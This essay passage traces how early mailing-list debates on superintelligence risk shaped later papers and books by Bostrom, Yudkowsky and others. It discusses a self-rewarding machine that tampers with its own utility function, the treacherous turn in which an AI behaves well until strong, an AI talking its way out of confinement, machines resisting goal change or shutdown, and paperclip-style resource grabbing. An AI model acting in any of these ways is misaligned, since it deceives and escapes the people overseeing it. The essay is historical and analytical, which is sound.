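When Suydam said that he was not worried about the military's obedient machines, Menezes replied on 26 August that people can constrain a machine's utility function only "up to the horizon of our own intelligence". His example was a cleaning system that contaminates a house with enough radiation to keep people from interfering with the cleaning for thousands of years. He said that the real threats were ones that the most intelligent person alive could not anticipate, and that this was not one of them because he had thought of it.

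Menezes's argument works well against lists of prohibitions, which depend on the makers foreseeing each case. If the machine can find a million ways to keep people out of the house and its makers have banned the thousand they thought of, 999,000 remain. The argument works less well against general rules, which can sometimes cover cases nobody foresaw. A rule that the house must stay fit to live in forbids the radiation and countless other plans that nobody has imagined, much as a proof that a program sorts every list covers lists that nobody has written down. The makers would still have to say what "fit to live in" means and get the machine to act on that meaning.

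Suydam thought that a dangerous machine would have to invent new models of the world and act on them, and that nobody was close to building one. Menezes answered that known methods had already become much more impressive with more data and computing power, as Google's translation service had. Suydam replied that a chess program needs to examine only a few hundred million positions a second to beat people, whereas nobody can list the possibilities in the real world. He argued that the threat from an AI is limited to the scope of its utility function. For example, he said, a self-driving car might discover a route that no ordinary map program would find, but it could not decide to get past a traffic jam by helicopter.

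Menezes objected that the car stays on the road because of the set of actions available to it, not because of its utility function. Working with evolving programs had taught him not to trust his intuition about what such a set rules out. Suydam explained that he had meant hiring a helicopter, and that the car would never consider it unless engineers either added the option or let the car build its own model of the world. Menezes said that the engineers might be giving the car more freedom than they assumed.

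Suppose a car's utility function scores a safe journey only by how few minutes it takes. The usual route takes 50 minutes, an ingenious one takes 40, and a hired helicopter would take 15. A car that knows only about roads chooses the ingenious route. If it learns about helicopters and gets access to a bank account, the same function leads it to hire one. Menezes was therefore right that a narrow goal does not keep a machine's behaviour narrow. Suydam was also right that the behaviour stays narrow while the machine does not know about other options, but this protection disappears as the machine becomes more generally capable, which is when people would most need it. By the end of the exchange, Suydam accepted that even a limited system might do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it.

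### How small the seed might be

On 28 August Menezes suggested that a program for general intelligence might fit into 1,000 lines of Lisp, a programming language. Suydam said he would be shocked if it did. John Clark defended the idea by estimating how much information human DNA holds. The genome has 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. He thought it would fit on half a CD when compressed, yet it is enough to make a baby, including the brain.

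Meeker pointed out that a baby then learns a great deal from its surroundings, and that this information should count too. Clark answered that an AI would also learn. Much of the rest of the thread was about whether the genome contained all the instructions. De Morsella brought up the chemical switches that turn genes on and off, and later gut bacteria, and Clark asked whether the key to consciousness was in our poo.

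Clark's calculation shows that a small amount of information can start something very complicated. It gives no reason to think that 1,000 lines would be enough, and 750 megabytes is much more than that. But Menezes saw that Meeker's point made the idea more frightening, because a short program that could learn from everything on the internet, running a thousand times faster than a brain, would soon contain far more than its makers had written. Anything they had put into it to make it friendly would have to keep working after all that learning.

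A member called Pierz found the discussion amusing. He called the danger "an absolutely theoretical risk" and compared research on it to building weapons against aliens. He thought computers were dangerous because they were stupid, and recalled the Soviet officer who prevented a nuclear war by disbelieving a computer that reported incoming missiles. He considered it a bug when a program did something its programmers had not told it to do and could not explain.

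Pierz was closer to Menezes than he realised, because the machine that irradiates the house also rigidly carries out an instruction, without human judgement about what the instruction was for. Greater intelligence makes the machine better at following the instruction but does not by itself supply that judgement. Suydam admitted he had no idea how seriously to take the threat, since he was sceptical but some "awfully smart people" were worried. On 5 September Meeker ranked the threat well below natural stupidity, and de Morsella agreed, noting that Google's car still needed a careful map of every driveway.

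### A puzzle worth 98 points

Two years later, Menezes had changed his mind about where such machines would end up. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) distinguished designed intelligences, which get an explicit utility function from their designers, from evolved ones, whose implicit utility function is to persist. Evolved creatures' hunger, loneliness and desire for status are rules of thumb that serve this goal. He argued that people can safely expect only evolved intelligences to want to survive, but wrongly expect it of every intelligent system.

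His own cleaning machine is a counterexample. It did not evolve, yet it took drastic steps to prevent interference, because it could not clean the house if somebody stopped it. As Clemmensen had argued about computing power in 1996, a machine can pursue something merely because it helps achieve whatever other goals it has.

The main argument of the paper uses a children's puzzle. Eight numbered tiles sit in a grid of nine squares, and at each step the player slides a tile into the empty square. The aim is to put the numbers in order. If *n* is the number of steps so far, the machine's utility function gives

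100 − *n* if the tiles are in order, and −*n* if they are not.

In the example, the tiles are two moves from the right order, so the best honest score is 98. Menezes then lets the machine replace its utility function with one that returns infinity however the tiles are arranged. The machine makes the change because no honest solution can score as high, and then becomes inert because it has nothing left to gain. The new function need not return infinity, since a constant score of 99 would already beat 98.

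He thought that no safeguard could prevent this for ever, because a superintelligence can by definition find methods that its designers cannot imagine. But a mind that far outperforms humans would not necessarily win every contest with them. It could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, for example, because either player can force a draw. So whether a safeguard would hold depends on the particular safeguard.

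### Which function judges the rewrite

The step from 98 to infinity has a more serious problem. Infinity is the new function's score, but the machine, like RatioBot, still uses the old function when it decides whether to make the change. The table compares the options, assuming that rewriting the function takes one step.

| Plan | Score by the old function | Score by the new function | Score by whichever function is installed at the end |
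|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle honestly | 98 | infinity | 98 |
| Rewrite the function and stop | −1 | infinity | infinity |
| Rewrite the function, then solve the puzzle | 97 | infinity | infinity |

Rewriting wastes a step under the old function. The new function gives no reason to rewrite either, because it scores the honest solution just as highly. Rewriting comes out ahead only in the last column, which compares numbers from two different functions. A machine would choose on that basis only if it were a reward-maximiser, that is, if it sought a high number from whatever function was installed.

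The puzzle introduces the utility function as what the machine uses to compare plans, which gives the machine no particular reason to want an infinite value. The argument then treats the function as a meter in the environment that the machine wants to read high, so that tampering with it makes sense. Menezes came close to noticing this shift. He wrote that a designed machine's utility function has an ambiguous position because it belongs both to the machine and to its environment, and that people usually treat it as something the machine can consult but not control.

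*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes agents that only maximise reward from agents whose utility function values states of affairs, a distinction that Menezes needed. It also suggests that a reward-maximiser may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. In that case, Menezes's argument would apply only to machines that never become clever enough to act on it. The suggestion is doubtful, though, because a reward-maximiser could learn about its hardware the same way it learns about anything else.

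The paperclip machine that Miller and colleagues imagined rewrites its goal, but only to serve the old one. A constant score also does not put tiles in order. Menezes's conclusion is therefore false as a general claim about designed machines. It still has some force for machines that training has turned into reward-seekers, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that training can sometimes do this.

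Even then, the machine may not be "inert". Once every outcome scores infinity, it has no reason to act, but also no reason to stop what it is already doing. It would have no reason to resist being switched off, since that scores infinity too. A machine whose goal was to keep its reading high would have a strong reason to resist, as would the pleasure machine in Bostrom's 1997 essay.

### Protection, selection and the inert machine

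Menezes concluded that better safeguards make a machine more dangerous. He imagined a scale of intelligence with two marks, one at the human level and one at the level needed to defeat the best protection humans can devise. Between the marks, the machine is intelligent enough to be dangerous but still has the goal its makers gave it, so the familiar risks apply. Above the second mark, it goes inert. But before it gets there, it might start an evolutionary process among machines, whose products would pursue their own persistence above everything else. This is more likely to happen first if the protection makes it harder for the machine to rewrite its function.

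To illustrate the race with invented numbers, suppose a machine has a 1% chance each month of starting an evolutionary process and a 9% chance of breaking its protection. Evolution then comes first about 10% of the time. If better protection cuts the monthly chance of a break to 1%, evolution comes first about half the time, and at 0.1%, about 91% of the time.

This follows only if the machine would rewrite itself as soon as it could. If it judges changes by its present goal, a weak safeguard would not make it harmless, and a strong one would not postpone anything. The paradox also leaves out the machine's owners. Nobody would pay for a superintelligence that stops working, so its makers would revise the design until they had one that kept going. This would select for machines that do not go inert, even if no machine ever started an evolutionary process.

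In November 2017 Menezes asked the list what it thought of the paper. Jason, a member who had some sympathy with it, made a similar point about machines that copy themselves. He argued that as long as they multiply faster than they go inert, selection will favour those least inclined to rewrite their utility functions. If he was right, a world in which most superintelligences did nothing would still end up full of active ones. For example, if 99 machines are of a type whose numbers fall by 5% a month because so many go inert, and one is of a type whose numbers grow by 4%, after five years there will be about 5 of the first type and 11 of the second. The argument applies only to machines that copy themselves and pass on their differences, but software is easy to copy.

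Jason also asked whether a machine free to choose its own utility function would prefer endless pleasure or define its utility so that it was best off dead. The function in the puzzle gives both the same score, so it can't be used to decide between them. Jason thought a conscious superintelligence would base its utility on the value of experiences and, since experiences take time, would have a reason to go on existing.

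Menezes concluded that attempts to encode human ethics in a utility function are "ultimately futile", and that researchers should study consciousness and evolution instead. He allowed one exception, for the case where conscious beings do something that maximising utility cannot explain. He and Marchal both doubted that people could program a machine to be good, Marchal because he thought nobody could write the goodness down, and Menezes because he thought the machine would delete it.

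### How independent Menezes was

The paper repeats the core of Bostrom's 1997 post on machines that can reward themselves, but does not cite it. It does cite Bostrom's 2003 essay with the paperclip example, his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which discusses wireheading, and two works by Yudkowsky. It also tells Minsky's story about a machine that turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem, and gives Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as one of its sources. Members of the Everything List had been sharing MIRI's material since at least January 2014. Menezes therefore had easy access to the main line of discussion, and his paper cannot count as an independent recurrence of the wireheading argument.

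Menezes probably had not read Bostrom's 1997 post itself, since he never mentions its remedy of an external goal, which anyone who had read the post would have needed to answer. His claim that protection makes a machine more dangerous has no counterpart in the post. It seems to be his own, and most likely came from his work on evolving programs.

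## What passed from the lists into papers and books

Menezes cited Bostrom's papers and 2014 book but apparently had not seen the 1997 post that made Menezes's argument first. Few people outside the Extropians list could have known about it. Bostrom developed several of his mailing-list arguments in papers of 1997, 2003 and 2012, but none of these papers cites a post. Scholars seldom cited emails, so a missing citation is weak evidence about where an argument came from. Dates, wording and who took part in each thread are better evidence.

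### Posts that became an essay

On 1 February 1997, four days after the post on self-reward, Bostrom (1997) asked the Extropians in *Attractors and Values* whether advanced civilisations tend to reach the same state wherever they start. Bostrom's essay of that April, *Predictions from Philosophy?*, repeats the opening of *Attractors and Values* almost word for word under the same title, and also reprints most of the post on self-reward. In July, when the list was discussing what would determine the consequences of the Singularity, Bostrom answered that it could be the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that built the first superintelligence, and referred readers to the essay.

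In the essay, Bostrom also turned disputes from the list into research questions for a new subject he proposed, the philosophy of superintelligence. One was whether rules that made a machine good would be hard to reconcile with flexible thinking, as Sandberg had objected to Voss in August 1996. Another was whether a superintelligence could outwit people who had taken strict precautions, as Bostrom had argued against Hanson. He also asked whether people could use one superintelligence to control another, which is close to Hanson's proposal that AIs police each other.

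Bostrom thanked Hanson, Sandberg, Finney and Dai for discussions and comments, but did not connect any of them to a particular question. His references include an article by Hanson in *Extropy* and a private communication from Leitl. He was evidently willing to credit other members of the list, but treated the list as conversation rather than as a source to cite.

### The machine that seems decent

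In September 1996 Bostrom described a malicious machine that seems to care about human welfare while it nudges society towards disaster. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave the persuasive machine a simpler task, suggesting that it might talk its handlers into releasing it even if it were confined to an isolated computer and could communicate only by text. As preliminary evidence, he cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments of 2002, in which Yudkowsky played the AI in a typed conversation with a volunteer who had to decide whether to let it out. The first two volunteers both let it out. One of them was McFadzean, the Extropians list's administrator.

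Vinge's 1993 essay included the idea that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out, and Yudkowsky used this argument against Crocker in December 1996. Yudkowsky later staged a demonstration, a role-play with two volunteers, and Bostrom cited it in an academic paper. Because the demonstration came from the lists, the citation helps trace the argument from there into academic work. The role-play is weak evidence of how a real operator would behave, and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations.

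In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued instead that a machine that only wants to calculate the digits of pi might help people for as long as this gets it more digits. If its situation changes so that destroying humanity would get it more, its behaviour takes "a sinister turn". The machine need not be malicious or have deceived anybody. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reintroduced deception and called the result the "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it expects people to stop it otherwise, then attacks once it is strong enough to win.

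The treacherous turn is closer to what Yudkowsky told Hibbard in May 2003 than to anything in Bostrom's 1996 post. Yudkowsky called the machine's sudden switch to mannequins "A nice, invisible, silent kill." Muehlhauser's timeline includes a precedent from fiction, Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a program fakes its own death to grow in secret. Bostrom certainly carried from the list to his book the general worry that a machine might only look decent. It is unclear where he got the more specific reasoning, since he had several possible sources and could also have worked it out himself.

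### Self-reward disappears and returns

Bostrom reprinted the self-reward argument in 1997, but neither the 2003 paper nor the 2012 paper contains it, probably because he had come to assume the 1997 remedy, an external goal. In 2003 he recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, and such a machine has no reason to tamper with a reward signal.

The argument reappeared in *Superintelligence* as wireheading. Bostrom imagined a machine that aims to maximise its future reward, and does so by short-circuiting its reward pathway and holding the signal at its highest value. He warned that such a machine could still seek enormous resources to protect the signal, a danger the 1997 essay only hinted at. Hutter and Dewey had both published work on machines that corrupt their own rewards by 2014, so Bostrom may not have gone back to his old post.

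### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's view of whether intelligent minds would share the same goals changed while he was on the list. On 4 September 1996 he still counted moral convergence among the ways the first AI might turn out bad. The 2003 paper omits moral convergence and gives only two ways a superintelligence might lack goodwill towards humanity. Its programmers might make a mistake, or its makers might build it to serve only themselves.

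In the 1997 essay, Bostrom still used the idea of convergence to help explain why nobody has seen aliens. If there is a sound reason not to colonise space, every superintelligence might discover it and persuade or force its civilisation to stay at home. He called this the strong convergence hypothesis and thought it less implausible than it looked. In December 1998, however, Yudkowsky relied on a similar convergence to keep people safe, and Bostrom replied that a mind could recognise the good without wanting it. Yudkowsky may not have caused the change, but answering him gave Bostrom a reason to work out the opposing view in detail.

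The debate also influenced the argument that a machine would keep its goals. In February 1999 Bostrom had told Brown that a being does not want to change a fundamental value. In his 2003 paper, he put this in terms of friendship: someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. He added that the argument need not apply to humans, whose competing drives may leave them without any top goal. Yudkowsky had pressed him on this point by listing the changes in his own values. The published argument is therefore narrower and better than the one Bostrom first sent to the list.

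Bostrom's 2012 paper also kept a smaller concession from 1999, when he had allowed that a "mind-scan" situation might give someone a rational reason to change a fundamental value. The first of the paper's four such exceptions concerns agents whose goals others can perceive. Such an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, for example, so that others will trust it enough to make a deal. Bostrom cited a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman for this exception, though he had known of something like it at least eleven years before that paper.

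In his 2012 paper, Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and defended it more carefully. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty makes a fully rational being moral and still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

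This answers the claim that intelligence must bring goodness with it, which Yudkowsky had defended in 1998. But the answer depends partly on the definition. A moral realist could accept the thesis and still expect that any mind able to do science and politics as well as people do would, in practice, also acquire the moral faculty. Bostrom cited David Hume and modern philosophers in this part of the argument, but no list members.

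In December 2004, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He thought he would have made the mistake even if people on the Extropians list had not kept questioning him about it. He put more of the blame on the adults who had told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He and Nick Bostrom, his opponent in 1998, later wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* together.

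Yudkowsky may also have persuaded Bostrom, at least for a time, that superintelligence should be built soon. In 1998 Yudkowsky already wanted this, but Bostrom was willing to wait. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "as soon as possible", with great care, would probably minimise the overall risk. He reasoned that if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both technologies, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could protect them from nanotechnology.

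Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 30% risk. If people develop nanotechnology first, they survive both with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. If they develop superintelligence first and it removes the risk from nanotechnology, they survive with a probability of 70%. But if rushing raises the risk from superintelligence above 44%, waiting is safer. Moravec had used a similar argument in 1988, so Bostrom did not need Yudkowsky to suggest it. By 2014 Bostrom was saying that a sane humanity would postpone superintelligence.

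### Means that serve almost any goal

For instrumental convergence, the second thesis of the 2012 paper, Bostrom credited two "pioneering" 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He did not mention Clemmensen's version of August 1996. Bostrom was posting in the parent thread at the time and mentioned Clemmensen there on 4 September. The same day, Clemmensen sent that thread the example of the machine that turns everything into computing capacity. Bostrom very probably read it. It is impossible to tell from the paper whether he remembered it sixteen years later, because the paper names the people whose work he was using when he wrote it.

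Bostrom also explained why a machine with a modest goal would want unlimited resources, which Clemmensen had not done. His example was a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that it counted correctly, and then to check the checks.

Suppose the machine starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance of having miscounted, and each round of checking removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first round raises its chance of success by 0.0009 and the fifth by 0.00000009. The benefit never reaches zero, so a machine with free resources and no other use for them would never stop. But if it had even a slight preference for leaving things alone, it would stop after a few rounds.

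The paper also includes Hanson's 1996 objection, but without his name. Bostrom admitted that taking everything might not benefit an agent with rivals of similar power, and that nobody yet fully understood how such rivalry would affect the argument. In a footnote, he observed that people might be threats to a machine and were certainly physical resources. An example of each had appeared on the lists, in Yudkowsky's Goldbach story and Clemmensen's computing machine.

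### The word "control"

The phrase "control problem" became widely known through *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter with that title. Voss had used the subject line "Controlling AI" in August 1996, and Bostrom had hoped to write a paper on controlling a superintelligence in December 1998. The word "control" is too common for these earlier uses to show that the book's phrase came from the lists. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect the machines "to take control", and anyone could have thought of people controlling machines without reading the lists.

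In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals. Most proposals list members had made by 1999 fit one of his headings.

| Proposal on the Extropians list | Closest method in the 2014 book |
|---|---|
| Crocker: hardware that stops the machine from acting until it has earned trust | Boxing |
| Hanson: property, law and the threat of punishment | Incentives |
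| Voss: goals that the designers assign in advance | Direct specification |
| Sandberg: AI that begins as an extension of human minds | Augmentation |
| Bostrom: a machine that works out what people mean by "good" | Indirect normativity |

The resemblance is loose in places. Sandberg wanted people and machines to depend on each other, whereas Bostrom's "augmentation" means starting with a mind that already has acceptable motives and making it more intelligent. The resemblance also doesn't prove influence, since anyone who thinks about the problem for long enough will probably consider locks, rewards and built-in goals. But the table does show that Bostrom had encountered nearly the full range of options by the age of 26. In the book's acknowledgements, he thanked Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, among many others, and said that its influences were too numerous to document fully.

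### Where the paperclips came from

The best-known example in the field is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the 2003 paper, it resists any attempt to change this goal and converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The example combines two older ideas, that a machine might consume everything to achieve a limited purpose and that the purpose might be worthless.

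Muehlhauser's timeline traces "pointless" optimisation back to Good's 1970 paper, but this misreads Good. He was imagining a society of machines, with no single shared goal, that carries on in a complex and interesting way after humanity has died out. That world is pointless because nobody conscious is there to find it interesting, whereas a universe of paperclips would be a waste even if the machine that made it were conscious.

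Minsky is a better candidate for the first idea. A standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, credits him with a program that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the conjecture with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). No dated text by Minsky has turned up, and the story varies, as stories do when people pass them on by word of mouth. The version that Yudkowsky passed on to the Extropians in October 2000 used the Goldbach conjecture instead. His *Creating Friendly AI* describes a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

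Clemmensen's version is the oldest of the three in the surviving record. In January 2002, shortly before the paperclips appeared, Broderick reposted to SL4 the 1996 essay with the neutron-star example. Clemmensen did not specify the machine's final goal because he argued that nearly any goal would lead to the same result.

The example's worthless goal comes mainly from Bostrom. In the 1997 essay, the religion that wins control of the Earth converts as much of the cosmos as it can into whatever it values. Bostrom suggested giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions praising its god, like enormous prayer wheels. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he considered a superintelligence that wants only to turn the universe into park benches. By the end of that year, every part of the example had appeared except the paperclips. The 2003 paper cites the collection that includes Bostrom's comment.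 The collection's website also has Finney's post and others from the list discussion, so this is the closest the paper comes to citing the list.

The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, which referred in passing to a pure computational intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom's paper was for a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and it was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's message was therefore public more than four months before the paper. But speakers usually submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written his before March. The two men knew each other's work, and either could have heard the example from the other.

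Yudkowsky has said that he thought of the paperclip example first, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message. He remembered writing about an AI that had escaped its makers' control and whose goal was most efficiently satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody seems to have found that message. The March 2003 message contains nothing about molecules, but the "tiny little micromachined mannequins" of that May are similar, as are the molecular smiley-faces of 2006. He may be remembering a lost post or combining several surviving ones. By February 2004 he could mention "making lots of paperclips" on SL4 as the alternative to a stable Friendly AI without explaining it.

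The uncertainty shows in successive versions of LessWrong's wiki entry on the *paperclip maximizer*. Editors first credited the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and later to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. They also renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" and added that people had misunderstood the original lesson. By their account, the makers gave the AI some goal other than making paperclips, but it internally developed one that looks arbitrary to humans.

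That is an important way for an AI to fail, and arguably a more realistic one than a badly worded instruction. But the correction is weak as history, because Yudkowsky's sentence of March 2003 is too short to support either reading, and the supposed original lesson depends on what he said years later. In his paper, Bostrom plainly blames a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in designing the goal system. On the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to write "paperclips" in public, but Bostrom had already described the same kind of machine in 1998 and was the first to publish the paperclip version with its consequences. Neither was an independent discovery, because both men had taken part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge.

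### How others have told the history

Muehlhauser credited the Extropians with hundreds of discussions that produced important new ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed. He gave no examples, because his timeline ends in 1993 and he mistakenly believed that the posts before 1998 were private. Dai questioned whether the project had been worth the effort. Muehlhauser answered that history could reduce hero worship and help estimate how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He had also thought there was a remote chance that the old literature contained a good idea that was new to him, but he had not found one.

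That last remark is easy to overrate, because Muehlhauser had searched work published up to 1993 and so it does not apply to the lists. He was also the head of the Singularity Institute, and a reader who knows one set of arguments well will tend to recognise those and overlook others. For example, he classed Good's paragraph about machines without consciousness under pointless goals, an idea he already knew.

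*Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) reviewed Bostrom's book alongside a collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Goertzel compared Bostrom to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had made rigorous the arguments about the Singularity that Vinge and others had made informally. He wrote that, of the big ideas in Bostrom's book, "every one was articulated at some point previously by Eliezer Yudkowsky". He admitted that this was a little unfair to Bostrom, who had contributed many detailed ideas.

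Goertzel had known both men for years, and he was right that Yudkowsky had discussed most of the book's themes in public before 2014. But the dated posts contradict his account of who thought of what. Bostrom described the self-rewarding machine in January 1997, and in 1998 he defended the separation of intelligence from goals against Yudkowsky's attacks. Clemmensen stated instrumental convergence in 1996, and the idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Good. Yudkowsky's influence is easier to see in the ideas of a confined AI that persuades people to release it and of a top goal of friendliness. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites him for both. Goertzel seems to have compared the book with Yudkowsky's later writing and with his own memories, in which the two men's 1998 positions were already reversed.

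Recent critics are more interested in the list's ideology than in its arguments. In their 2024 article *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat Extropianism as one of seven connected movements that they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements explain why companies are trying to build general AI. James Hughes, the transhumanist who had argued for democratic regulation, and Eli Sennesh objected to earlier versions of this criticism in 2023, saying that it lumps together people whose politics have little in common.

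Muehlhauser thinks the list passed on ideas that anybody could pick up, while Gebru and Torres think it passed on values that still direct the research. The archive partly supports Gebru and Torres, since the same few people appear in the threads, the institutes and the acknowledgements. It gives less support to the view that the values stayed the same. In 1996 hardly anyone on the list asked what a superintelligence should do for people who had never heard of it, but in 2003 Bostrom wrote that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He also listed a machine that served only its makers as one of the main dangers.
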